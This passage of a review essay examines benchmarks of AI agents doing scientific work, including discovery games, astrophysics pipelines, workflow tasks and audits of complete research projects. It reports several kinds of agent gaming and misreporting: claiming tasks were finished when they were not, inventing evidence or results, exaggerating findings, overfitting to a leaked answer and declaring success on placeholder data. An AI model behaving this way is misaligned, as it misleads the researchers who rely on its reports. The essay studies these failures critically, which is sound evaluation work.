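*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, October 2025), an earlier benchmark, varied the difficulty more systematically. It changed the operators and exponents of 12 textbook laws to produce 108 new ones, and placed each new law in three settings. In the first, the agent measures the law directly. In the others, the law is part of a simple or complex system, and the agent has to use known equations to isolate it. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right mathematical form, whatever its constants.

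The best of the eleven models, GPT-5, found 75.9% of the laws. Unlike Corral, the study varied the difficulty of the laws and the complexity of the systems around them independently, so their effects can be separated. GPT-5 scored 90.3% on easy laws that it could measure directly. Harder laws lowered this to 87.5%, and a complex system around easy laws lowered it to 72.9%. With hard laws in complex systems, it scored 40.3%, so it could evidently handle either difficulty fairly well, but not both at once. In this hardest setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.7% and the other nine models scored below 6%.

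Noise made the correct form of a law harder to find. Even a noise level of 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%, and accuracy fell further as the noise rose to 0.1. The prediction error stayed fairly stable, so here too an agent could predict well with the wrong law. Newer models may be less affected by noise. In one DiscoverPhysics world with 26 particles, Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50% noise. It noticed that identical experiments gave different results and planned to average over repeats.

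Giving agents a tool to run code had mixed effects. GPT-4.1 improved from 5.8% to 18.9%, probably because it no longer had to do the arithmetic itself, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models use the code to refine an early formula instead of looking for others. Phrases such as "what if" became rarer in Gemini's reasoning once it had the tool. Zheng and colleagues call this evidence only correlational, but the pattern is similar to one in GPT-5.5, which Wiemann and colleagues suspect of settling early on an answer.

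These models are now old, though researchers still use the benchmark. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) runs it with newer models but without noise, which removes one of its main difficulties. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a control scene, which the other tests lack. Fourteen of its base scenes each change one physical law of a room with moving balls, while the control keeps normal physics, so any altered law an agent reports there is false.

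### Whether models look for refuting cases

Simpler games show more clearly how models choose their tests. In a game that psychologists first gave to people in 1960, the player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule. The player proposes further triples, learns whether each one fits and tries to name the rule. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the player guesses "even numbers rising by two". Triples such as 8, 10, 12 fit both rules, so testing them never exposes the mistake. Testing 1, 2, 3 does expose it, because that triple fits the hidden rule but not the guess.

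Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, played 80 such games with each of eleven model configurations. Success ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every configuration proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that did not, and configurations that proposed non-fitting triples more often tended to succeed more. When the researchers prompted the models to consider opposites or a second, complementary rule, the average success of the six reasoning configurations rose from 42% to 56%. Because the researchers changed the models' behaviour themselves, this result is better evidence than the correlation that the way models test their guesses affects their success.

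A model can also succeed more often without doing more to refute its hypotheses. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the number of refuting tests it proposed for each confirming test fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A model might be given three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals", so its first guess is usually too narrow. The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of 100 games, and only 27% of its tests were examples that fit its current guess. For models without extended reasoning, that share was 66% to 82%, and none won more than 41% of the games.

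The game was designed to reward testing cases that the current guess excludes, because only those cases can show that a guess is too narrow. When a guess is too broad, the useful test is a case it covers. In the failed oscillator run, for example, the agent's hypothesis of a constant attraction covered all times, but the data supported it only at short times. The agent needed to check its prediction at a time it had not yet tried.

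Models that test hypotheses well can still consider the wrong kinds of law. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter. These guesses may have caused the losses, or the model may have made them only after running out of better ideas. Either way, the problem is the same as never considering the right kind of law.

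The second-best model in this game was gpt-oss-120b, at 68%. Yet it often left claims untested in Corral and passed no world in DiscoverPhysics. It can look for refuting cases when each move is a short list of words, but this ability did not carry over to longer tasks, where it also had to handle tools, formats and calculations.

### Games whose rules must be found by acting

Progress has been fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Untrained members of the public could solve every game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes a score based on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, it scores (h/a)², up to a cap,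 so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the two models that led DiscoverPhysics, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The first failure it lists, "True Local Effect, False World Model", would also describe the failed oscillator run, in which the agent was right about the first moments but wrong about how the world worked.

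The scores rose within months. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November. The last two figures come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in November.

The standard and adapted setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on reasoning effort, and at least 96.7% on the adapted setup at every level of effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings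 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model.

Counting the higher scores is reasonable. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer. The effect of memory also matters for reading older studies such as Corral, whose scaffolds shortened long histories, because an agent that loses its earlier reasoning will look as if it ignores evidence.

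The format of the games may also have held back the early models. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. On these text versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official benchmark, needed a median of 24 steps, compared with 23 for humans. The ARC-AGI-3 technical report argues that perception was not the obstacle, because a hand-built scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game without changing how it saw the grid, though the same scaffold left it at zero in another game. Five games are too few to settle the question, and the public games are easier than the private ones used for the official scores.

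At least one language-model agent can now work out unfamiliar rules by experiment. GPT-6 Astra won the games and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything.

Scientific inference requires more than the ARC-AGI-3 games do. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals. An action therefore has the same effect whenever the player repeats it in the same state, and the game signals when a level is complete. In DiscoverPhysics, the measurements are noisy, some causes are invisible, and the agent gets no confirmation that its law is right. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't score explanations, so an agent can win with a partly mistaken idea of the rules.

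The same model can also score very differently on the two tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 but passed more than a fifth of their attempts at DiscoverPhysics. Their low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games were a poor guide to how well they could find a hidden law. A perfect score may be no better a guide, but no one has yet run the newest models on both tests to check.

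## Workflow tasks with checkable answers

In workflow tasks, the evaluator usually has a reference answer to compare with the agent's, and the agent has no hidden law to find. Corral had only 15 such tasks, so larger collections give a better picture of what goes wrong. Many of the agents' failures are silent errors, though agents also crash and run out of time.

### A correct setup and a wrong curve

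In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent on 18 tasks. CMBAgent is an open-source system that divides an astrophysics analysis among several language-model agents. Fourteen of the tasks were calculations with CAMB, a standard program that predicts properties of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. CMBAgent did these in one-shot mode, which has no planning or review stage.

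Rawat and Flek compared three systems, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini, and ran each system ten times on each task. A run scored zero if it produced no numerical file of the right shape. Otherwise

score = parameter accuracy × numerical accuracy

Parameter accuracy compares the settings in the agent's code with the correct ones, and numerical accuracy compares the resulting curve with the reference curve.

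CMBAgent averaged 0.85 when it could look things up in CAMB's documentation and 0.15 when it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini on its own, answering in a single call, scored close to zero. (The paper's abstract runs the last two together. The sixfold improvement it mentions is relative to 0.15.)

The type of failure also changed. About 91% of the lone model's runs produced no valid file, which anyone would notice. With the scaffold but no documentation, 62% of runs produced a valid file, but 47% of all runs had settings that were at least roughly right and a curve that was wrong. So about three quarters of the runs that appeared to work produced the wrong curve.

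Documentation removed most of these errors, but agents still failed two tasks nearly every time. One of these tasks shows how a silent error arises. CAMB outputs a power spectrum, which gives the strength of the variations in the radiation at each angular scale, labeled by ℓ. A higher ℓ means finer detail. Cosmologists write the spectrum either as C_ℓ or as ℓ(ℓ + 1)C_ℓ/2π. CAMB returns the second form unless the user sets raw_cl=True.

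The task needed plain C_ℓ, but most runs left out the CAMB option that returns it. CAMB ran normally, and the output file had the right columns and length, but each value was off by a factor of ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π. This factor is about 1 at ℓ = 2, about 1,600 at ℓ = 100 and about 100,000 at ℓ = 800. Rawat and Flek report an error factor of roughly 100,000. The average score on the task was 0.09.

Looking at the plot might not have helped, because textbooks nearly always show the scaled form, and the wrong curve would have looked more familiar than the right one. Every run also left out the contribution of gravitational waves, so adding the option would not have been enough.

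In the other task, the agent correctly calculated how well a correction works at each angular scale, then replaced all those values with their average, which produced a flat line. Half of the numerical accuracy depends on how closely the agent's curve follows the rises and falls of the reference, and a flat line doesn't follow them at all. The average score was 0.02.

### Fits that the agent should have questioned

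The other four tasks were research problems with published answers. CMBAgent attempted each one five times in its multi-step mode, in which it plans the analysis, assigns steps to specialised agents and retries failed steps. The score for each quantity is 1 if the agent's value equals the published one and falls linearly to 0 at three standard errors away.

One problem was to infer the dark matter halo around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the orbital speeds of its gas and stars. The fit has two unknowns, the halo's total mass and its concentration (how tightly the mass gathers towards the centre). These are hard to separate because a heavy, diffuse halo has most of its mass beyond the outermost measured orbit, where it has little effect on the data.

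In one run, the agent reported a dark matter halo with 8.5 times the published mass and a concentration of 1.2, compared with the published 6.8. At 40 kiloparsecs (130,000 light years) from the centre, the usual formula for such halos gives an orbital speed of about 144 km/s for the agent's halo and 154 km/s for the published one. The difference in speed is larger nearer the centre, but Rawat and Flek describe the agent's overall fit as visually acceptable.

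The masses reported by the five runs differed by a factor of almost 800. Two runs gave concentrations below 2, and a third gave a value of about 30, the upper limit that the fit allowed. The report from one run noted an elongated contour, the typical sign that a change in one quantity can offset a change in another, but no report included a warning that the result might be meaningless. A second run would probably have revealed the problem, but a user who stopped after one would have had a precise number with a small error bar.

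The supernova task had the best score, 0.97, but it also contained a silent failure, though probably not the one that Rawat and Flek describe. The agent had to fit dark energy's share of the universe and the Hubble constant, which is the present rate of expansion. It got the dark energy share right, and only that value counted towards the score. It reported a Hubble constant of 69.99 ± 0.34 with no warning. Supernovae alone can't determine this constant, because a dim supernova nearby looks like a bright one far away.

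Rawat and Flek criticise the agent for adding the Hubble constant to the fit without permission, but the prompt they print asks for it as one of two free parameters. They also say its value merely reflects the range the fit allowed, 50 to 90, but a result that reflected only that flat range would have an uncertainty of about 11.5, not 0.34. More likely, the distances in the data file already assume a supernova brightness equivalent to a Hubble constant of about 70, and the fit recovered that assumption. If so, the agent's number still isn't a measurement of the Hubble constant, and the agent should have warned that it wasn't.

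### From knowing the method to carrying it out

GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, and better ones presumably make fewer mistakes with CAMB's options, but newer models still have trouble with longer analyses. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 98 tasks, selected in review from 647 candidates and built from published data and researchers' own projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The prompt describes the problem and the data but leaves the choice of analysis to the agent, so the tasks are less guided than the CAMB calculations.

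Zhang and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the outputs against rubrics written by experts, without knowing which model had produced them. The highest averages were 57.38 out of 100, for GPT-5.6 Sol itself in OpenAI's coding scaffold Codex, and 57.31, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The 0.07-point gap is too small to rank the two.

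The lowest score was 22.12, for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude Code. It scored 15 points higher in Codex, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code.

Zhang and colleagues group the failures into three patterns. In one, the agent knows the relevant science but doesn't turn it into the right procedure. For example, a magnet's magnetisation at a given field depends on whether the field is rising or falling, so measurements over a full cycle form a loop with two branches. The loop's width is one of the quantities the analysis is meant to find. Some agents recognised this effect but never separated the branches by the order of measurement. Treating the points as a single curve mixes the branches and can hide the width.

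In a more serious case, an agent was asked to measure proteins from a community of microbes, but the raw mass-spectrometry files were missing. The agent noticed this and built a simulated analysis from protein sequences and annotation tables. Without spectra, it had nothing to quantify, so the only sound output would have been a report that the data were missing.

Some agents also combine text, images and numbers poorly. To measure nanoparticles in a microscope image, an agent has to recognise the particles visually, outline them using differences in brightness and convert pixels to nanometres with the scale bar. Some estimated the diameters by eye. Others relied on brightness alone and counted parts of the background as particles. These mistakes come early, so they affect every later count and average.

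In the remaining pattern, agents fail to reconsider an early decision. In crystallography, the analyst first works out the crystal's symmetry and then refines a structure that fits it. A chemically implausible structure suggests that the symmetry may be wrong, but agents often kept refining the structure. They checked that the code ran and the files existed.

A real scientific check can also become a formality. In one quantum simulation, an agent varied the precision settings and got almost the same answer each time. This normally suggests that the calculation has converged, so more precision wouldn't change the answer. But the answer will also stay the same if the settings have no effect on the calculation, perhaps because the code never uses them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something like this happened here. The agent could have checked by trying a setting so coarse that the answer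 ought to change.

Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common each pattern is. The boundaries between the patterns also aren't sharp. For example, one agent designed valid DNA constructs that could not separate the effects the experiment was meant to study. Zhang and colleagues list this as a failure to combine types of evidence, but it looks more like a failure to turn knowledge into a procedure.

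Some failures may not be the agent's fault. According to Zhang and colleagues, the test environment included every library a task needed. In a microscopy task, however, the agent found that specialist tools and key packages were missing, and it couldn't install them. It improvised a poor substitute, but a human analyst on that computer couldn't have done the standard analysis either.

### Reporting a task as finished

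*FrontierChallenge*, by the Apodex Team, examined whether agents tell their users when they can't complete a task. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, passed 20.6% of the 97 workflows, and the worst, GLM-5.2, passed 3.1%. Average scores for partial progress ranged from 67.5 to 87.9. The team also makes one of the tested models, but there is no sign of favouritism, since that model passed at most 12.4% of the workflows. The team's report on its model, *Apodex 1.1* (2026), repeats the pass rates under a different name for the benchmark.

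The Apodex Team searched the final messages of 970 Claude Code runs for language that implied completion. It found such language in 90.1% of the 121 runs that passed and 75.5% of the 849 that failed. Of the roughly 750 runs whose messages implied completion, about 109 (15%) had passed, compared with 12% of all runs, so a user learns almost nothing from such a message about whether the run passed.

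Not all of the 641 failed runs with completion language made a false claim. The search only matched words, so a message such as "I completed the analysis but could not validate the last table" might well count. The agents also couldn't see the scoring rubric, so some may have met every requirement they knew of. Completion language was less common in runs that scored below 50 (61.2%), which suggests that agents have some idea when a run has gone badly.

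Error messages were no better guide to whether a run would pass. At least one tool call failed in 94.2% of passing runs and 80.7% of failing runs. Agents could evidently recover from errors that the software reported, and the failing runs mostly fell short in ways that produced no error message.

A run passes only if it scores at least 99.9 points out of 100. A judge model grades many of the requirements, and the score is the average of three judgements. If the judge wrongly deducts one point in one of the three, an otherwise perfect run averages 99.67 and fails. Some failures may therefore be due to inconsistent judging.

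This could matter most in fields that rely heavily on the judge. The judge found shortfalls in 97% of failed runs in materials characterisation, but in only 43% of failed runs in quantum chemistry. The best pass rates were 9% in materials characterisation and 60% in quantum chemistry. The Apodex Team acknowledges that grading may explain part of this difference. Each model also attempted each task only once.

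Literature searches show what agents do when they can't find the evidence they need. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems from late 2025 on 103 tasks, such as finding a paper from a vague description or filling in a comparison table from many papers. OpenAI's Deep Research had the best overall score, at 49.39%. However, weighting its four task-type scores by the number of tasks in each type gives an average of only about 36%, so the published total must use some other weighting.

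Some agents gave up after a few searches and concluded that the paper didn't exist, when a different query might have found it. Others searched for a long time without success, then accepted a paper that met only some of the conditions and invented details to make it seem to meet the rest. The second failure is much worse for a researcher, who might search again after being told that nothing was found but would stop looking after being given a false match. Tang and colleagues give examples of both failures but don't report how often each occurred.

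### What an answer key can detect

Checking against a reference answer is a very good way to catch errors that look harmless in a report. Zhang and colleagues publish an example task that compares the stability of ruthenium oxide catalysts, one of which lasted 64.1 seconds and another 549 hours. The correct ratio is 30,833, but an agent that overlooked the units would get 8.6. The rubric accepts an error of 0.1%, so the agent would lose points however well it wrote up the result.

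The same rubric is much less sensitive to the scientific conclusion. The agent must choose the best of five explanations for the catalysts' stability. Choosing the right one earns 5 points out of 100, as many as verifying the checksums of the input files. An agent that chose the wrong one could lose few points if it calculated everything correctly, filled in the required tables and gave reasons for its choice. A reader may be unable to tell from a score of 57 on such a rubric whether the agent failed at the science or at the procedural requirements.

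Comparison with a reference also can't always identify the cause of an error. Rawat and Flek tried to flag runs in which the curve had the right shape but the wrong units. Their rule requires a concordance above 0.8, where concordance is a measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical curves. If a curve is k times too high everywhere, its concordance with the reference is at most

2k / (k² + 1)

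This is 0.8 when k is 2 and about 0.00002 when k is 100,000, so the rule can flag a curve that is up to twice as high as it should be, but not one that is wrong by a factor of 100,000, as in the CAMB task. That run still scores close to zero, but an engineer who counted the flags would conclude that the agent rarely gets its units wrong.

Sometimes the evaluator misreads a good answer. One of CMBAgent's research tasks was to find the planetary mass at which the relation between mass and radius changes. The published value is 127 ± 17 Earth masses. In one run the agent reported a logarithm of 4.94, which Rawat and Flek treated as an inconsistent unit that ruled out a comparison. As a base-10 logarithm, 4.94 would mean an absurd mass of about 87,000 Earths, but as a natural logarithm it means about 140, which is within one standard error of the published value. The agent should have labelled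 the number, but its answer was probably fine.

The score also depends on how precise the published value is. In a task on gravitational lenses, the agent found a ratio of about 1.05, compared with a published 1.019 ± 0.008. This 3% difference is almost four standard errors, so the run scored zero. If the published uncertainty had been 0.03, the same answer would have scored about 0.66.

Neither CMBAgent score gives credit for a warning, which is their largest omission. If the agent had written that its spectrum looked 100,000 times too large and that someone should check the units, its score on the CAMB task would have been the same. A scientist deciding whether to use the result would need that warning. Rawat and Flek had to assess whether the agent gave such warnings separately, by reading the multi-step outputs, and they rated all four research tasks as failures.

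### Success rates in OpenAI's own research

Work inside a laboratory rarely has a known answer to check against. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimates cover work done between August 1 and October 18.

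Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks, with length measured by the time a person would probably need. Between March and October, OpenAI found that the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave agents over this period, so better agents may not account for all of the rise.

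EconoTimes doesn't report how OpenAI decided whether a task had succeeded. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that the success charts in OpenAI's September report left out uncertain outcomes. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 50 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Silent errors also inflate the success rate, because a researcher who doesn't notice an error will count the task as a success.

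The 25% figure leaves 75% of complex coding tasks of this kind, which would include any that an agent completed after a researcher stepped in. TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the whole 75% as failures. Tasks completed with help can be common. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed it.

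The two kinds of work are also hard to compare. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, and if only one training run in five had a problem, an agent that always reported that all was well would be right 80% of the time. Separate rates for missed problems and false alarms would be more informative than the 79%.

Still, these are real assignments, which few benchmarks offer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them, and so overstate what agents can do in messier work. He reports that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure.

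The direction of the gap is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Naam converted scores from a general capability index into task lengths instead of using direct measurements. Some real assignments may also be impossible to complete, which would lower OpenAI's figures without showing any weakness in the agents.

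## Records of complete research projects run by agents

A research project produces plans, code, data files, drafts and reviews. An evaluator who has all of these can check the project's final claims against the work behind them, even when nobody knows the right answer. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 800 agent-run projects in a collection called AutoResearchEval, in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*.

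The 100 tasks are based on published papers in seven domains: biology, chemistry, physics, geophysics, materials science, medicine and scientific computing. In the 70 open-ended tasks, the agent is told what the field believed and what remained unexplained, but not how the paper resolved it. One of these tasks asks whether zirconium atoms move through certain alloys faster than a popular theory predicts. The other 30 tasks have a measurable target, such as the accuracy of the best published method.

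Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task once. Claude Code ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, while Codex ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini CLI ran Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each run could last up to four hours and had six stages: planning, literature search, execution, analysis, writing, and the agent's review of its own report. The average run took 92 steps.

### Labelling the failures

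Experts first read complete records without a checklist and grouped the faults they found until no new kinds appeared, which gave 45 failure patterns. Each pattern has a root cause. Of the 45, 37 belong to one of the six stages and eight span several. A judge agent running on Claude Opus 5 then examined all 800 records. It could open the research agent's files and repeat quick calculations, which allowed it to catch reported numbers that no program had produced. A second pass matched each problem to a pattern.

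Three experts independently labelled 50 runs, and agreement between them (kappa) reached 0.85 after five rounds. The judge's kappa against the experts was 0.75 for patterns and 0.83 for root causes, compared with 0.53 and 0.62 for a model that read only the transcript in a single call. These figures are stronger evidence than Corral's because the experts labelled the runs themselves instead of approving a model's labels. But the experts revised the definitions between rounds, apparently using the same 50 runs, so agreement on new runs may be lower.

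The agreement may not carry over to the full collection either. On the 50 runs, the judge had an accuracy of 92.1%, a precision of 85.4% (the share of its labels that the experts shared) and a recall of 80.7% (the share of the experts' labels that it found). Together these imply how many failures the experts marked. If π is the share of all pairings of run and pattern that they marked, the judge missed 0.193π and wrongly added

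0.807π × (1/0.854 − 1) = 0.138π

The total, 0.331π, must equal the 7.9% of labels that were wrong, so π is about 0.24, or 11 of the 45 patterns per run. The judge must therefore have marked about 10 patterns per run in the 50 runs, but it averaged 15.9 across all 800. The 50 runs came from all eight systems, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Fei and colleagues may have calculated the figures differently, but if the judge was harsher on the full collection, the published failure rates are too high.

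### Three root causes

The table gives the share of runs that show each pattern, with the lowest and highest share for any one system.

| Failure pattern | Stage | Root cause | All runs | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a severe flaw in its review and doesn't fix it | Review | Depth | 82.5% | 60–92% |
| Exaggerates findings or hides negative results | Writing | Integrity | 78.1% | 69–88% |
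| Draws a conclusion the results don't support | Analysis | Grounding | 77.5% | 72–81% |
| Writes code that differs from the stated method | Execution | Grounding | 72.1% | 54–87% |
| Tests a claim in a circular way or by a shortcut | Execution | Integrity | 69.0% | 64–74% |
| Measures something other than the real objective | Planning | Integrity | 68.1% | 64–74% |
| Stops searching the literature too soon | Search | Depth | 54.9% | 45–71% |
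| Cites invented or untraceable evidence | Search | Grounding | 26.4% | 13–61% |
| Has execution faults or unstable calculations | Execution | Engineering | 25.8% | 8–44% |
| Invents results | Analysis | Grounding | 15.6% | 3–36% |

Fei and colleagues describe grounding, depth and integrity as cognitive root causes. These three causes account for 92.1% of the 12,712 labels, and engineering accounts for the rest. The imbalance is partly due to the taxonomy, which has 38 cognitive patterns and only 7 engineering ones. But the average cognitive pattern also occurs in more runs, 39% compared with 18% for the average engineering pattern.

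In a grounding failure (31.0% of labels), a claim does not match the code, data or literature that should support it. For example, a GPT-5-mini agent studied the energy use of small neural networks and wrote in its report that removing half of a network's connections reduced the energy to about 596 picojoules. Its results file lists 1,191.4 picojoules for the pruned network, the same as for the full one. The agent had halved the number in the report, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections. Comparing the report with the results file would have exposed the mismatch.

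Depth failures (27.6%) include narrow searches, weak self-review and persistence with a failing plan. In one case, an Opus 4.8 agent calculated the energy difference between two mirror-image forms of a molecule. Its model gave 2.0 kcal/mol and a control gave exactly zero, and the agent made this contrast its main result. In its review, the agent noted that the control had to give zero because the calculation used identical sets of positions for both forms, and that individual energies scattered by about 9 kcal/mol, more than four times the effect. The agent still called the difference "robust" in its conclusion, and the automatic grader gave the run full marks.

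In an integrity failure (33.5%), the agent reaches its goal by a method that can't justify the conclusion. A DeepSeek agent tried to explain why four compounds with different positive ions decompose at different temperatures. It already had the published temperatures, and it adjusted six parameters until its model reproduced them to within about 0.1 degrees. It then reported this agreement as the discovery of a mechanism. A close fit is weak evidence for any mechanism when the model has six adjustable parameters and only four temperatures to match.

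A measurable target doesn't prevent this kind of failure. In one task, the agent had to learn the solutions of equations from training data. The instructions happened to mention the exact solution of one equation, sin(πx), so the agent submitted that formula and never read the data. The judge found overfitting to the grader or leaked test data in 81 runs. Some of these runs may not have had a measurable target, so these problems affected at most about a third of the 240 runs that did.

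The root causes overlap. In another run, an agent reported that a simple model predicted a building's heating and cooling load 22.4% better than a neural network. Its review noted that the neural network had learned almost nothing and called the finding "uninterpretable", but the 22.4% figure stayed in the abstract. Fei and colleagues class this as an integrity failure, although the Opus agent behaved in much the same way in the mirror-image run, which they class as a depth failure.

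### Do agents lack a loop for checking and revising?

Fei and colleagues trace all three cognitive root causes to one deficit, the lack of a "metacognitive loop". An agent with such a loop would compare its claims with its evidence, change any claim the evidence didn't support, and ask whether its whole approach made sense. Their main evidence is the most common pattern in the table, in which the agent finds a severe flaw and delivers the report anyway.

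The instructions explain part of that 82.5%. In the open-ended tasks, the agent had to reread its finished report as a sceptical reviewer, add a section naming the weakest point in the argument, and say what evidence would change the verdict. It wasn't told to revise the report afterwards, so an agent that followed these steps exactly in a flawed project would show the pattern. But the instructions also required a conclusion that hedges honestly where the evidence is weak, and the Opus agent in the mirror-image run didn't meet that requirement.

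A low rate of leaving known flaws uncorrected isn't necessarily a good sign. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 60%, probably because it noticed fewer flaws. Its self-reviews were superficial in 54% of runs, compared with 18% for Opus 4.8. It also had the highest rates of exaggerated findings (88%) and omitted limitations (79%).

The judge also had to meet quotas. An automatic checker normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than 28 problems, or fewer than three about the self-review. After a rejection, the next attempt had to list at least five more problems than the last. Only four patterns in regular use describe a poor self-review, and the average run shows 2.2 of them. The second pass could leave a problem unlabelled, which reduces the effect of the quota, but a judge that must list three faults in every self-review will tend to find some in good ones. The quotas also make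 the systems look more alike, because the judge has to find about as many problems in a careful project as in a careless one.

The records also contain checks that worked. One agent timed its training code at 14.67 seconds per step and recognised that start-up work had inflated the figure. It measured again and got 0.10 seconds, then repeated the test with real data and adopted the slower result of 0.22 seconds. The project still failed because the agent ended its session while the training was running. Another agent raised its overall score from −10.04 to −1.96 over five attempts, though it finished by working on a subproblem it had already won and neglected the one lowering the average.

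Agents can evidently check and revise their work, at least while they are running code. Programs give them errors, timings and scores to respond to, but they get no such feedback once the report is written. Agents may seldom carry a criticism from the review into the conclusion unless something forces them to. This narrower diagnosis fits the records at least as well as a general lack of self-monitoring, and it agrees with FrontierChallenge, where agents often recovered from failed tool calls but still delivered incomplete work.

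The broader diagnosis is also hard to refute, because almost any scientific mistake can be described as a failure to check something. An experiment could test it by requiring agents to reconcile the abstract with the review before they submit. If the flaws then disappeared, the agents would already have had the ability to check. Fei and colleagues did not run this experiment. They attribute the deficit to the models, but each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight ran in Claude Code, so their data can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

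### Four projects followed closely

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of six agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper from the fourth after review by humans and several AI systems.

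Six faults recurred. The agents fell back on defaults from their training data, such as outdated software packages, even when the instructions named newer ones. They departed from the planned method when it became difficult to carry out, and over long tasks they lost track of earlier decisions. They declared success despite obvious failures. They also lacked practical knowledge of the field and designed weak experiments.

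Agents drifted from their research plans in small steps. One plan called for a new kind of planner that searches a tree of possible actions. Training kept timing out, so the agent repeatedly simplified the design until only a basic standard method was left. Each change may have been a reasonable way to get the program running, but the final program could no longer test the original idea.

In other cases the agents reported that they had validated a hypothesis when the measured error was exactly zero or the reward signal was a placeholder. An error of exactly zero is so rare in real data that an experienced researcher would suspect a bug, such as the program comparing a set of values with itself.

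The successful project began with the hypothesis that inconsistent answers from a language model could reveal attempts to get around its safety training. When the method performed badly, the agents investigated why and found that well-trained models refuse in almost identical words, which the method counts as a sign of safety. Such refutation-driven revision was uncommon in Corral. But the human researchers had chosen the project ideas, stepped in during execution and toned down some of the claims. This was also the only project that didn't require training a model, so its errors were easier to repair.

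Four projects can show that a fault occurs and how it develops, but they provide very little evidence of how often it occurs. With one success in four, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 81%. Even a fault that appeared in all four projects might occur in only about half of all such projects. The projects also used the same chain of agents and the same models, so they are not really independent tests, and those models are now old.

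AutoResearchEval adds some of the missing breadth by covering newer models from several companies. Its judge found code that differed from the stated method in 72% of runs and exaggerated findings in 78%. The quotas make the exact rates doubtful, but drift and premature claims of success clearly occurred in more than one system.

### A society of 936 agents

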